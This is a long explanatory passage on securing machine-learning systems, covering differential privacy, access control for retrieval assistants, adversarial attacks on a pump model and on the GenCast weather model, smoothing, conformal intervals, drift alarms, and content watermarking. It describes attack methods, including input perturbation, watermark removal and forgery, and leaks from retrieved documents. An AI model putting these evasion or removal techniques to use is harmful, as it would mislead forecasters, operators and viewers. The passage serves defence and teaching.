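Shortening each example's gradient to a maximum length C limits how much that example can change the parameters, and adding noise proportional to C hides much of the remaining effect. The model can still learn patterns that thousands of examples share, because their gradients add up in the same direction while the noise does not grow with the batch. Private training therefore works best with large batches and plenty of data.

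### What the guarantee means for an attacker

The limit on membership inference follows directly from the definition. Let S be all the results that would lead an attacker to say "member". If the person's record was in the data, the probability of a result in S is the attack's true-positive rate. If the record was absent, that probability is the false-positive rate. Substituting these into the definition gives

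true-positive rate ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate + δ

This holds for any attack method and any amount of outside knowledge. The table shows the highest true-positive rate an attacker can achieve with a 1% false-positive rate, if δ is negligible.

| ε | e^ε | Highest true-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.1% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.7% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 7.4% |
| 4 | 54.6 | 54.6% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 99.97% |

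The last figure comes from exchanging D and D′ in the definition, because the formula above would give an upper limit above 100%. At ε = 8, the proof gives no useful protection. A model with that guarantee may still resist every known attack, but only testing can provide evidence of that.

Testing can also expose a false privacy claim. Vassilev and colleagues recommend privacy auditing, in which testers often plant artificial records, called canaries, in the training data and then try to detect them in the finished model. If they detect 30% of the canaries with a false-positive rate of 1%, and the test is large enough to rule out chance, ε must be at least ln 30, or about 3.4, so a supplier's promise of ε = 1 would be false.

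Even when ε is small, the guarantee protects only individual records in the training data. It does not stop anyone from copying the model, and it does not hide facts about groups. Vassilev and colleagues cite several papers in which differential privacy failed to prevent property inference. A model that has learned that a symptom indicates a disease can also reveal something about a patient who was never in the data.

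### How repeated releases use up the guarantee

Noise protects less if people can repeat a query. Someone who gets the noisy disability count 100 times, with fresh noise each time, can average the answers and come close to the true number. The ε values of separate releases therefore add up. In Near and Darais's example, ten analyses with ε = 0.1 each have a total of 1, although more refined accounting can sometimes prove a smaller total. An organisation can set a maximum total, called a privacy budget. Once the budget runs out, the system must refuse new queries, which protects confidentiality but reduces availability.

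A privately trained model avoids this problem between updates. Its developers use the privacy budget during training, and anything people compute from the model afterward has the same guarantee, however many questions they ask. The firm needs query limits to protect the model itself, but not to maintain the guarantee for the training records. Retraining uses more of the budget. If the firm retrains its applicant model every month on overlapping records, with ε = 1 each time, simple addition gives a total ε of 12 by the end of the year.

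### Judging a privacy claim

NIST wrote SP 800-226 partly because suppliers may claim that their software makes it impossible to identify anyone. Near, Darais and colleagues (2025) completed the final version in March 2025. According to the draft, ε ≤ 1 gives strong protection in most cases, but many organisations have used values of up to 20. The 2020 US census release used a total ε of 19.61. At that value, e^ε is about 330 million, so the formula by itself gives almost no assurance.

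The unit of privacy is what the two datasets are allowed to differ in, and Near and Darais consider it more important in many ways than ε. If the unit is one job application, a person who applied six times at ε = 1 has a guarantee of only ε = 6. The privacy blog *Ted is writing things* lists a Google service that publishes travel statistics with ε = 2, where the unit is one person's data for one week. Added up over 52 weeks, the ε for a year of that person's travel could be 104. A buyer should ask for the unit, ε and δ together, since the same ε can give very different protection depending on the other two.

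The buyer also has to consider risks that the formula doesn't cover. Differential privacy does not protect exact statistics that the firm publishes from the same records, or a database that an intruder copies. Programming errors can also break the guarantee, so Near and Darais advise using well-tested software libraries. Gary Howarth, who co-wrote the final version, says that small groups tend to stand out and may need more noise, and that there is no simple rule for balancing privacy against usefulness.

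### A language model trained with differential privacy

Developers can train a whole language model with differential privacy, as Google did with VaultGemma, which has 1 billion parameters. In *VaultGemma* (2025), Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues report ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, with training batches of about 518,000 sequences. The privacy protection reduced the model's performance to roughly that of an ordinary model from five years earlier, and *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) found it less factually accurate than Google's similar-sized Gemma 3.

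To test for memorisation, the researchers took about a million samples of the training data, gave the model 50 tokens from each and compared its continuation with the next 50. They counted a continuation as memorised if it was identical or differed by no more than 10%. They found no memorised text in VaultGemma, but some in every ordinary Gemma model they tested.

The guarantee of ε = 2 applies to each sequence of 1,024 tokens, which may contain several short documents or part of a long one. This is much weaker than ε = 2 for each person, because someone whose details appear in many sequences gets less protection. The training data could also include the same document up to seven times. If a private letter fills one sequence and appears seven times, its ε could be as high as 14.

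VaultGemma's 13 trillion training tokens make about 12.7 billion sequences, so its δ is slightly larger than 1/n, where n is the number of sequences. A δ that large would be alarming for a procedure that might publish a random record, but it is less so for training with Gaussian noise, which doesn't normally fail in this all-or-nothing way.

Some developers apply differential privacy only when they fine-tune an existing model. Sinha and colleagues warn that this leaves the original training data exposed and can create a false sense of security. If a company fine-tunes a model on its personnel files, this approach may still cover the records the company is responsible for, but the company can't call the whole model private.

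### Cheaper measures for generated text

Deduplication means removing repeated passages before training. Language models are more likely to memorise text they have processed many times, so this reduces the risk with little downside. It also makes a guarantee like VaultGemma's more meaningful, because fewer people's details are spread over several sequences. Exact copies are easy to find by comparing hashes, but near-copies, such as the same letter with a different date, require a looser comparison. Deduplication does not guarantee protection for a secret that appears only once.

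An operator can also block verbatim repetition by indexing passages from the training data and stopping the model whenever its answer reproduces, say, 50 consecutive tokens from them. This works reasonably well for a song lyric or a page of a novel, where the exact wording matters, but poorly for personal information, because "Jane earns £61,000" discloses as much as "Jane's salary is £61,000". Sinha and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by Ippolito and others whose title says that preventing verbatim memorisation "gives a false sense of privacy". The filter can also create a leak. If it blocks only passages from the training data, an attacker who gets the model to write a suspected passage can learn from the block that the passage was there.

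Some services return the probability of each token along with the text. Like confidence scores, these probabilities can reveal training data, since an unusually high probability for a rare passage suggests that the model was trained on it. Withholding them makes membership inference and model extraction harder, but an attacker can estimate them by repeating a prompt and counting how often each token appears. If a token has a true probability of 20%, 1,000 repetitions will usually give an estimate within about 2.5 percentage points. As with returning only labels, withholding probabilities forces the attacker to make more queries, so it works best with a query limit.

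Withholding probabilities and filtering outputs don't protect a model that people can download, because they can read the probabilities themselves and run the model without the filter. Deduplication and differential privacy still help, since they affect what the model learned. Google could therefore publish VaultGemma's parameters without weakening its differential privacy guarantee.

### Documents that the model reads at answer time

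VaultGemma's privacy guarantee covers only the data that Google used to train it. A company assistant built on the model could still reveal the chief executive's salary from a company document it retrieves, because the model can repeat retrieved text without having memorised it.

Adding differential privacy to the answers would not solve this, because each answer would have to be about the same with or without any one document. But an employee who asks how much parental leave she can take needs an answer that depends on a single document. *ScoreShield* (2026) applies differential privacy to the similarity scores used in retrieval. In one of its tests, accuracy fell from 55% without the protection to 39% at ε = 1. Accuracy came close to the original level only at ε = 100, where differential privacy puts no meaningful limit on what an attacker can learn.

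The company instead has to decide who may read each document and apply that decision before the search. The software should search only the documents that the employee could open herself, using her access rights rather than the assistant's. If the index splits documents into passages, each passage needs the same access rights as the document it came from. The software also has to check current rights, because an old copy of the index may still list someone who left the finance team yesterday as having access.

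Access checks are less reliable when they happen later in the process. Suppose a search retrieves a confidential redundancy plan and the operator has told the model to keep it secret. An employee who asks about redundancies may get a paraphrase of the plan, or a refusal such as "I can't discuss that plan", which confirms that it exists. Removing forbidden documents after the search but before the model reads them prevents both leaks. However, if the search returns only the five best matches and all five are forbidden, the employee gets no answer, even when a permitted document would have helped.

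Saved conversations and stored answers need the same access rights as the documents they draw on. If the assistant saves an answer it gave to a manager and reuses it for a junior employee, it bypasses the check on the original documents. Access rights can't stop an attack like EchoLeak, in which the victim was entitled to read the stolen files, so the company also needs to control where answers can be sent.

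Differential privacy becomes useful again when employees may see totals but not the records behind them. If the assistant reports that a team of 12 earns £50,000 on average, and then reports £49,000 for the remaining 11 after one person leaves, anyone can calculate that the leaver earned £61,000. To prevent this, the assistant could send such questions to a separate program that adds noise and keeps a privacy budget, so that the model never receives individual salaries. If the program caps each salary at £200,000 and uses ε = 1, the noise changes the average by about £17 for a company of 12,000 people, but by about £16,700 for the team of 12. The assistant can therefore give a useful average for the whole company, but should decline to give one for the team.

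## Keeping forecasts and scores within checked limits

Access rights and privacy guarantees limit what an answer reveals, but they don't make it correct. If a model predicts that a pump will last another month and it fails the next day, the plant loses production even though no confidential data leaked. Safety engineers, operators of industrial systems and bank supervisors therefore try to limit how far anyone can distort a prediction and what a wrong prediction can trigger.

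This approach suits predictive models because a forecast is usually a number with a known meaning. Engineers can decide in advance which values are possible, compare the forecast with an independent measurement, and later find out what happened. The limits work the same way whether a bad value comes from an attacker, a dirty sensor or a programming error.

### How small changes add up

At the plant, evasion could mean tampering with a sensor or with the message it sends. This shifts the pump model's weighted sum of inputs, known as the log-odds. Suppose the plant scales every reading so that one unit equals its usual spread (one standard deviation), and the weights are 1.2 for vibration, 0.8 for temperature and 0.5 for hours since the last service. A pump with an 80% chance of failure has log-odds of about 1.39. If someone lowers each reading by 0.25 units, the total falls by

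0.25 × (1.2 + 0.8 + 0.5) = 0.625

The score drops to 68%, just below the plant's 70% threshold, so the software opens no work order. None of the three readings looks odd, because each has moved by only a quarter of its usual spread.

If an attacker can change every input by up to ε, the largest possible change in the log-odds is

ε × (|w₁| + … + |wₙ|)

This sum tends to grow with the number of inputs. In an applicant model with 500 inputs, each weighted 0.1 or −0.1, changing every input by only 0.05 units could raise a score from 50% to 92%.

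Errors also spread when one forecast feeds another. An electricity company, for example, predicts tomorrow's demand partly from the expected temperature. If its model adds 100 megawatts for each extra degree on a hot day, a temperature forecast that is 5°C too high makes the company prepare 500 megawatts more than it needs. An attacker could cause this error by tampering with the weather forecast, without touching the company's own systems.

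### Fabricated storms in a weather model

Earlier research on attacks in renewable-energy planning assumed that the attacker could directly change the forecasts or the historical generation records. *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting* (Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck, 2025) instead studies small changes to the measurements behind a global forecast. It targets GenCast, a Google diffusion model that it describes as the leading AI weather system. GenCast uses the two latest states of the atmosphere to generate the state 12 hours later, then uses its own output to forecast further ahead. Weather agencies assemble the two starting states, which are grids, from satellite, balloon, ship and ground-station measurements.

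The researchers picked 100 cities at random from the world's 1,000 most populous and a random time in 2022 for each. To make GenCast predict extreme wind, heat or rain there, they altered the input grid for two days before that time. Each grid has 65,160 points and more than 5 million values. Over 50 rounds, their algorithm calculated which way to adjust the values to push the forecast towards the target, while keeping the added noise below a cap.

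The cap was 0.25% of the grid's normal error, measured as a standard deviation. About 100 satellites contribute data, so the researchers reasoned that an average satellite accounts for more than 1% of the error. They concluded that the cap understates what a satellite's operator could do.

| Forecast | Average noise needed to predict an extreme | Average increase at the 0.25% cap | Chance of detection |
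|---|---|---|---|
| Wind speed | about 0.08% | 30.7 metres per second | 3.07% |
| Temperature | about 0.08% | 24.6°C | 2.96% |
| Rain over 12 hours | under 0.05% | 221 mm | 0.20% |

The last column gives the chance that a statistical test would detect the smallest amount of noise that produced an extreme. The test assumes the defender knows the normal amount of noise exactly, which no weather agency does. The same test detected two older attack methods more than 95% of the time in all but one case, because those methods needed much more noise.

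The attack could also hide real disasters. In forecasts made from data two and a half days before each event's peak, the researchers removed the predicted rain of Cyclone Amphan (2020) from the region they targeted, erased a 2006 European heat wave, and moved Hurricane Katrina's predicted landfall away from New Orleans.

These results come from a simulation that gave the attacker several advantages. Imgrund and colleagues had the model's parameters, although this is realistic because developers publish many leading weather models. An attacker without them might need 1,000 trial forecasts, which would take about 500 days at one every 12 hours. Agencies also update their forecasts constantly, so a real attacker would have to keep tampering until people acted on the false one. The researchers changed the finished grid, whereas a satellite operator controls only some of the measurements that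 go into it. The abstract describes the attack as changing less than 0.1% of the measurements, but the experiments limited the amount of noise across the grid rather than the share of measurements changed.

A weather agency could run a traditional physics simulation whenever the AI model predicts an extreme event. This might expose a fabricated storm, but it would miss a real storm that tampering had hidden, because a calm forecast wouldn't trigger the simulation. Disagreement between the two forecasts also wouldn't prove tampering, since AI models sometimes predict extremes earlier and more accurately than simulations do. The researchers conclude that agencies should delay large-scale use of AI weather models unless they can fully trust the data sources.

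### Training on the worst case

Developers can make a model harder to move by training it on altered inputs. Ordinary training adjusts the parameters θ to reduce the average loss. Adversarial training reduces the average of the worst loss that an attacker could cause with a change δ no larger than ε:

minimise over θ: average of ( max over |δ| ≤ ε of loss(θ, x + δ, y) )

For each training example x with correct answer y, the algorithm searches for the small change to x that most worsens the model's answer. It then adjusts the parameters to improve the model's answer on the altered example.

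For the pump model, the search is trivial because the worst change follows directly from the weights. Training therefore favours smaller weights and may drop an input that helps only slightly but gives an attacker another value to alter. The model becomes steadier but can lose some accuracy on unaltered readings.

A large neural network has no such shortcut. If the algorithm takes ten search steps per example, and each needs about as much computing as an ordinary training step, training takes roughly 11 times as much computing. Imgrund and colleagues expect this to require too much computing for leading weather models, or to reduce their accuracy too much, though they did not try it. They recommend at least testing new models against attacks like theirs, because tampering is easier to detect if an attacker has to add more noise.

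Adversarial training does not guarantee protection against attacks that the search missed. A better search may find a damaging change of the same size, and an attacker who controls a sensor may make changes larger than the limit ε.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing provides a proof but requires running the model many times. The software makes, for example, 1,000 copies of an input and adds different random noise to each. The model classifies every copy, and the most common class becomes the answer. A small change to the input can't alter the vote much, because the noisy copies of the original and altered inputs largely overlap.

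If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, the answer stays the same for any change smaller than

r = (σ / 2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Here p_A is the probability of the winning class under noise, and p_B is the probability of the runner-up. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the standard normal curve, so 0.9 becomes 1.28 and 0.1 becomes −1.28. With σ = 0.5 and probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the radius is 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64.

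With two classes, a change of size d can at worst reduce the winner's share to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − d/σ). A change of 0.3 could lower it from 90% to about 75%, and a change of 0.64 could lower it to 50%, where the answer might flip. The software has to estimate the winner's share from a sample. If 900 of 1,000 copies agree, the 99.9% confidence lower bound on the true share is about 87%, which reduces the radius to roughly 0.56.

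The size of a change is its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. At the pump, the attacker could move one reading by up to 0.64 units, or all three by 0.37 each, without flipping the answer. For an input with 5 million values, an equal change to every value would have to stay below 0.0003 units. More noise widens the radius only if the votes stay as clear, but heavy noise hides differences the model relies on. Imgrund and colleagues note that no weather forecasting models have proofs of this kind yet.

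The proof shows only that the answer won't change if the alteration stays within the radius of 0.64 units. If the model was wrong about the original reading, it will be just as wrong about the altered one. The proof also doesn't cover corrupt training data, or an attacker who replaces today's vibration readings with last year's, since that change can easily exceed the radius. A plant can rely on the radius only if something else, such as a second sensor, limits how far a false reading can be from the true one.

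### Intervals from past errors

A maintenance planner may want to know how far off a forecast could be. Conformal prediction estimates this from the model's errors on earlier cases and gives an interval around the forecast. It works with any model, but a poor model produces wide intervals.

Suppose the plant builds a second model that predicts how many days a pump has left. It sets aside 99 past cases that the model didn't train on, compares each forecast with the real outcome, and sorts the errors by size. For a miss rate of 10%, it takes the error in position

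(99 + 1) × (1 − 0.10) = 90

If the 90th smallest of 99 errors is 6 days, a forecast of 20 days becomes an interval of 14 to 26 days. If the new case comes from the same source as the other 99, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest.

An attacker can break that condition, for example by lowering the vibration readings of a pump with 20 days left so that the model predicts 60. The interval then runs from 54 to 66 days and misses the true value. The attacker can do this to every pump, so the real miss rate could reach 100% while the system still reports 10%.

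If the plant knows that tampering can move the forecast by at most B days, it can restore the guarantee by widening the interval by B days on each side. With B = 5, it would report the forecast plus or minus 11 days, which always contains the interval it would have reported without the attack. If the readings have no limit, there may be no such B.

The 99 calibration cases also need protection. Eleven false records with very large errors would fill the top of the ranking, so the rule would select one of those errors and produce an interval too wide to use.

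Even without an attacker, the 90% coverage is an average over all cases. If nine pumps in ten are of a common type and the interval covers them 95% of the time, it could cover the rarer type only 45% of the time and still meet its target. The plant should check the miss rate for each type of pump, which requires more past cases.

### Checks around the pump model

Proofs depend on limits that the model can't enforce itself, so the plant needs checks around the model. The fullest official advice is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote with other agencies from the US and six other countries. Operational technology is the equipment and software that control physical systems such as pumps, dams and power stations.

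One of CISA's examples is a predictive maintenance system that can read plant data but not change anything in the plant. CISA also prefers that the plant push data out to the AI system, so that an attacker who takes over the pump model has no permanent connection back to the machines.

The plant can start by checking its sensor readings. A range check rejects a temperature of 900°C, but every reading in the earlier example would pass. Cross-checking sensors is a stronger defense. If three sensors measure the same vibration and the software uses the middle value, one false reading can't push the result outside the range of the two accurate ones. This protection fails if all three sensors report through the same compromised device. CISA suggests training staff to check AI output against other evidence, such as separate vibration or temperature sensors, voltage readings and their own senses.

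Limits on how quickly a risk score can change should depend on whether it is rising or falling. A pump can start to fail within minutes, so the software must let its score rise quickly. But wear doesn't reverse without repair, so if the score falls from 80% to 30% and nobody has serviced the pump, the software can keep the old score and flag the pump for inspection. To hide the failure, an attacker would have to start tampering before the score rose or also forge a repair record.

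The software can abstain when a case is too uncertain for a useful answer because the sensors disagree, the noisy copies are nearly tied, or the interval includes both an urgent and a harmless outcome. Someone then has to inspect the pump. If the model abstains on 5% of the plant's 400 pumps, 20 need inspection, but the maintenance team can visit only 12 a day. An attacker who can't falsify readings convincingly might therefore jam sensors to cause more abstentions than the team can handle.

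CISA advises operators to set thresholds at which they return to a system without AI. Besides fixed-interval servicing, the plant could service any pump whose vibration exceeds a fixed limit. This rule would catch fewer failures in advance, but engineers understand exactly when it works. It should use a separate sensor from the model, so that one sensor's false readings don't affect both. CISA also warns that people who rely heavily on AI can lose their manual skills, so staff need practice running the plant without it.

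### Alarms for drift

Forecasts can also go wrong gradually, as machines age or the plant changes its process. CISA recommends using statistical process control, a long-established factory method, to look for outliers in the model's predictions. Suppose six of the 400 pumps score above the threshold on an average day, and each pump crosses it independently of the others. The daily count then has a standard deviation of about 2.4, and the usual alarm limits, three standard deviations from the average, are 13.3 and −1.3.

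The upper limit would catch a sudden surge in high scores. The lower limit can never be crossed because the count can't be negative, so an attacker could suppress every warning without setting off this alarm.

A running total is better at finding missing warnings. Each day, the software adds 5 minus the number of high scores, resets the total to zero if it becomes negative, and raises an alarm when the total reaches 10. In normal operation, the total keeps returning towards zero. If an attacker hides half the failing pumps, the number of high scores averages 3 a day, the total grows by about 2 a day, and the alarm sounds after about five days. If the attacker hides only one pump, the total doesn't tend to grow, and only a scheduled inspection is likely to find the problem.

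False alarms also do harm because, as CISA notes, they distract operators and can cause unnecessary downtime. CISA advises operators to compare false positives with the base rate of real faults, as with a screening classifier. Its guidance is voluntary and leaves operators to set their own numbers. The goals in its worked example of a generator include warning of failures 30 days in advance and cutting downtime by 25%, but there is no target for how far a false reading may move the forecast.

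CISA is firmer about language models, saying they "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings because they can invent plausible but false information.

### When a model learns from its own effects

A good forecast can corrupt the records that the next model learns from. Suppose 100 pumps vibrate strongly, and 60 would fail within a month without servicing. The model flags 90, the maintenance team services them, and none fails. Six of the ten unserviced pumps fail. The records now show six failures among 100 strongly vibrating pumps, so a model trained on them may estimate a 6% risk of failure for such pumps. It would then stop flagging them, and they would start to fail again.

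NIST's version of this use case partly avoids the problem, because the plant updates the model with the maintenance that machines actually needed. A technician who finds a worn bearing can record it even though the pump never failed. But technicians mostly visit the pumps that the model flags, so a failing pump with a low score may leave no record until it breaks. The scheduled inspections that ignore the score help here too, because they add records of pumps that the model didn't flag.

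A retraining gate keeps a new model out of service until it has passed a fixed set of checks. CISA recommends updating models with new plant data and validating them in a simulated environment before deployment. At the plant, the gate could test the new model on records of confirmed past failures, stored where the retraining program can't change them. It could then list the pumps whose scores differ most between the old and new models, so an engineer can look for a reason. The person who approves the change shouldn't be the one who enters the repair records, and the plant should keep the old model so it can switch back.

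The gate has to compare each new version with a fixed reference as well as with the previous version. Suppose it allows average scores to fall by up to 2 percentage points at each monthly update. Someone who falsifies a few records each month could stay within that limit and still lower the scores by 24 points in a year. The drop would be obvious in a comparison with the original model.

### What US bank supervisors expect

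Banks were managing the risk of wrong models long before they worried about attacks on those models. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, issued with two other regulators in April 2026, replaces guidance from 2011. It covers statistical models and AI models that are neither generative nor agentic, and mainly concerns banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

The guidance describes much the same cycle as the plant's controls. Banks generally validate a model before first using it. If an urgent need prevents this, they can limit its use or monitor it more closely. Afterwards they compare its outputs with what happened, and adjust or rebuild it if it drifts outside their own limits. The Federal Reserve also wants experts who are independent enough to criticise a model and influential enough to get it changed. It asks banks to consider how several models might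 fail together because they share data or assumptions, as the weather and electricity models do.

However, the guidance concentrates on error and misuse rather than on people who try to fool the model. A fraudster who learns that transfers above £1,000 get high risk scores can send several of £900, and the comparison with real outcomes shows the losses only after they occur. For loans, the comparison is also incomplete, because a bank never finds out whether the people it rejected would have repaid. A bank that retrains a credit model only on its approved customers has the same problem as the plant.

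Supervisors won't criticise a bank merely for not following the guidance, but they can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices. In practice, they may ask for more than the guidance covers. Examiners have begun asking about "kill switches" and plans for AI failures in areas such as lending, according to unnamed sources in CNA's *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*.

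In November 2026 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued a separate framework to help its examiners assess generative and agentic AI. National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* says the framework covers restrictions on what a system may access, human approval for consequential decisions, and procedures to suspend a system or reverse its actions. The framework creates no new requirements. Mayer Brown's *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026) confirms that the April principles still apply to models that are neither generative nor agentic.

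A bank that replaced its credit-scoring formula with a generative model would therefore be covered by the other document, although it would still be making the same kind of decision about customers. It would need the new framework's restrictions on access and actions, but it should also keep comparing scores with repayments, since those records would be just as useful with the new model.

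## Marking generated content so that others can check it

A bank can use its records to check an old credit score, but someone who comes across a picture on social media has no records to consult and often can't tell by eye whether AI generated it. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2025 Microsoft study in which people correctly identified AI-generated images only 62% of the time.

Screening at the generator can't stop all deceptive uses of a picture, because the same picture can be harmless in one place and deceptive in another. A generated photograph of a collapsed bridge is harmless in a pitch for a film but could cause panic if someone posts it as news, and the provider can't know in advance which will happen. Viewers could judge the picture better if it came with evidence of its origin. Classifiers that look for signs of AI generation are a weak substitute. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel et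 al., 2025) describes them as generally less reliable than deliberate marks, and even an accurate classifier wouldn't necessarily show which system made the picture.

### Signed records attached to a file

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a project with more than 300 members, publishes a standard for attaching a signed history to a file. C2PA (2025) divides each record into assertions, a claim that connects them to the signer, and a digital signature. The assertions must include what happened to the file, such as "created" or "edited", and a cryptographic hash of its contents. They can also list the materials used to make the file, including the prompt.

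An image generator would compute the picture's hash, add it to the record and sign the record with the provider's private key. The viewer's software recomputes the hash, checks the signature with the matching public key, and checks that the authority that issued the signer's certificate is on C2PA's trust list. Any change to the file makes the check fail.

A valid signature proves that a recognised signer made these statements about exactly this file, but not that the statements are true. For example, someone could display a generated picture on a screen and photograph it with a camera that signs its pictures. The record would be correct, since the camera did take the photograph, but a viewer might wrongly conclude that the scene was real. Someone who stole a signing key could also sign anything until the certificate authority revoked the certificate.

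Certificates expire, so the signer can ask an independent authority for a time stamp, which shows that the file and its record existed at a certain time. C2PA's technical specification, *Content Credentials*, allows software to validate time-stamped signatures indefinitely, because the software can check that the certificate was valid at the time of signing.

### What happens when a platform strips the record

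Social media platforms commonly resize or compress uploads, which changes the file so that the old hash no longer matches. The platform's software may also discard the record. Anyone can delete the record or take a screenshot, which won't include it. A missing record is therefore no evidence that a picture is genuine.

C2PA's remedy is to keep a copy of the record in an online repository and hide an identifier in the picture as a watermark. The viewer's software reads the identifier and fetches the record. If the watermark is missing too, the software can compute a fingerprint of the picture and search for a near match. These fingerprints are similar to the perceptual hashes that image services use to find known abuse images. C2PA recommends that a person review the matches, since different pictures can have similar fingerprints.

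### A watermark in the choice of words

Text copied into an email loses any record attached to the original document, so a lasting mark has to be in the words. In one common design, the software uses a secret key and the previous token to divide the model's vocabulary at random into two halves for each new token, then slightly raises the probability of every token in one half. Readers notice little because most sentences can continue in several equally good ways.

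Anyone with the key can repeat the divisions and count how many tokens came from the favoured half. In an unmarked text of T tokens, about T/2 should, with a standard deviation of √T/2. The test measures how far the count is above that average:

z = (favoured tokens − T/2) / (√T/2)

If 130 of 200 tokens are favoured, z = 30/7.07, or about 4.2. An unmarked text would score that high less than once in 50,000 tests. But if a 40-token text has the same 65% share, 26 tokens are favoured and z is only 1.9. About 4% of unmarked texts that short would score at least that high by chance.

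Editing weakens the result quickly because each division depends on the previous token. If an editor replaces 60 scattered tokens out of the 200, the test loses those 60 and the 60 that follow them. The other 80 should still contain about 52 favoured tokens, but the 120 affected ones will contain only about 60. The total falls to 112 and z to 1.7. Translation removes the mark entirely because it replaces every token.

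Gowal and colleagues note that fully predictable text, such as a passage the model has memorised, can't carry the mark. If only one token can come next, raising its probability changes nothing.

The test also needs a strict threshold when it is run on many texts. A service that checked 10 million human-written passages of 200 tokens and flagged any with z of at least 4 would wrongly flag about 300. A teacher who sees one essay flagged should know how many essays the service has tested.

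### Google's invisible mark in pictures

SynthID-Image marks all the images that Google's AI generates. By October 2025 it had marked more than ten billion images and video frames. One neural network, the encoder, makes small changes to an image after the generator has finished it, so the system works with any image generator. Another network, the decoder, returns a score for whether the mark is present and separately reads a short message, called the payload, which can identify the model or the customer.

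Gowal and colleagues tested SynthID-O, a version for Google's partners that hides 136 bits in a 512-by-512-pixel picture. Hiding more bits would make the mark either more visible or easier to destroy. The researchers applied 30 everyday edits, such as cropping, compression and colour changes, to 10,000 photographs. They set the threshold so that the decoder would wrongly flag 0.1% of unmarked pictures.

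| | SynthID-O | Best of the other methods |
|---|---|---|
| Marks detected after edits of random strength | 99.98% | 90.62% |
| Marks detected after edits at their strongest | 99.72% | 83.37% |

The comparison may favour SynthID-O, because Google's researchers chose the edits and had trained their system to withstand common manipulations. The results are still strong for pictures that people crop and share without trying to remove the mark.

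As with screening classifiers, many flags would still be wrong if few pictures had the mark, so some platforms would need a stricter threshold. Gowal and colleagues set thresholds with a ranking method like the one behind conformal prediction, comparing each picture's score with the scores of known unmarked pictures. To limit false flags to one in a million, a platform would need about a million such pictures. The decoder can also abstain when the evidence is unclear.

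Google can update the decoder at any time, but it can't change the marks in pictures that people have already downloaded, so a weakness in the encoder permanently affects those pictures.

### Tests of removal and forgery

StegaStamp, an older watermark, held up almost perfectly in Google's tests when researchers added noise, overlaid text or logos, or lowered the pictures' quality. But in a removal contest at the 2024 NeurIPS machine-learning conference, the entry that placed fifth of 65 removed the mark from all 150 test pictures with little loss of quality, according to *Watermark Overwriting Attack on StegaStamp algorithm* (2025).

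*First-Place Solution to NeurIPS 2024 Invisible Watermark Removal Challenge* (2025) explains that entrants knew the watermarking method but not its settings in one part of the contest, and knew neither in the other. The second situation is closer to an attack on SynthID, because a commercial provider can keep its method secret.

*MarkNull* (2026) tested SynthID itself on 20 pictures from Google's Imagen 3. Google doesn't publish its detector, so the researchers asked Google's Gemini chatbot to check for the mark. The mark survived one attack but failed badly against more advanced ones. Twenty pictures are too few to establish a precise success rate or the cost of removing the mark from millions of pictures. Gowal and colleagues consider perfect security impossible and aim to make such attacks too expensive at scale.

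Forgery puts a false watermark on a genuine photograph. A politician could then dismiss real evidence as AI-generated. *Transferable Black-Box One-Shot Forging of Watermarks via Image Preference Models* (2025) found that a simple attack accurately forged two watermarks, CIN and MBRS, which add much the same pattern to every picture. The attack failed on Video Seal, whose pattern depends heavily on the picture.

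Google also ties SynthID's pattern to the picture. For extra protection, a provider can store a fingerprint of everything it generates and accept a mark as genuine only if the picture also matches a stored fingerprint. Signed records are much harder to forge than marks because the forger needs the signer's key, but they are also much easier to remove, which is a good reason to use both.

### Why no watermark survives every attacker

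*Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) proves that strong watermarks are impossible under certain assumptions. In the paper, a watermark is strong if no attacker with realistic computing power can erase it without significantly reducing the output's quality.

The proof assumes that the attacker can tell whether a changed output is still good, and can make random changes that often keep it good. It also assumes that repeating these changes can produce a wide range of other good outputs. Under these assumptions, an attacker who keeps every acceptable change will gradually move away from the original, until the result is close to a random good output. A useful detector must rarely flag unmarked outputs. If it flags only one in 1,000 of them, it has only about a one in 1,000 chance of flagging the attacker's final version.

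The researchers removed the marks of three language-model schemes this way with only a minor loss of quality. They expect the assumptions to become easier to satisfy as models improve. For now, the first assumption is doubtful for some outputs, such as legal contracts, because an attacker may not know enough to tell whether a change has damaged a clause.

The proof also concerns people who are willing to work at removing a mark, and many people have no reason to do so. A stock-photo library may want its generated pictures to stay labelled, and a student in a hurry may paste in an answer unchanged. Search engines and AI developers can use marks to filter generated material in bulk, where missing a few items does little harm. This argument is much weaker for a forged video of a candidate just before an election, because its maker has a strong reason to remove the mark.

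### Models that anyone can download

Marking is hardest with open models. If a separate program adds the mark, users can leave that program out, just as they could delete Stable Diffusion's image checker. Developers can instead train the model to include the mark in everything it generates, but someone with the model file can try to remove the mark with further training.

Gowal and colleagues warn that watermarks are particularly easy to remove if attackers have the decoder, because they can test each attempt on their own computers. Keeping the decoder secret is safer than publishing it, but everyone else must then rely on the provider to check pictures. Zhang and colleagues argue that checking watermarks requires institutions to coordinate in ways they don't yet. Even if every large company marked its output, viewers would need a tool that recognised all the marks, and they still couldn't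 use it to identify pictures from open models that don't add any.

Camera makers can also mark genuine photographs with a digital signature. A newspaper could then ask for a signed original instead of looking for evidence of AI. This works only for people with suitable cameras, so others might unfairly distrust an unsigned photograph from an old phone.

### What the law requires

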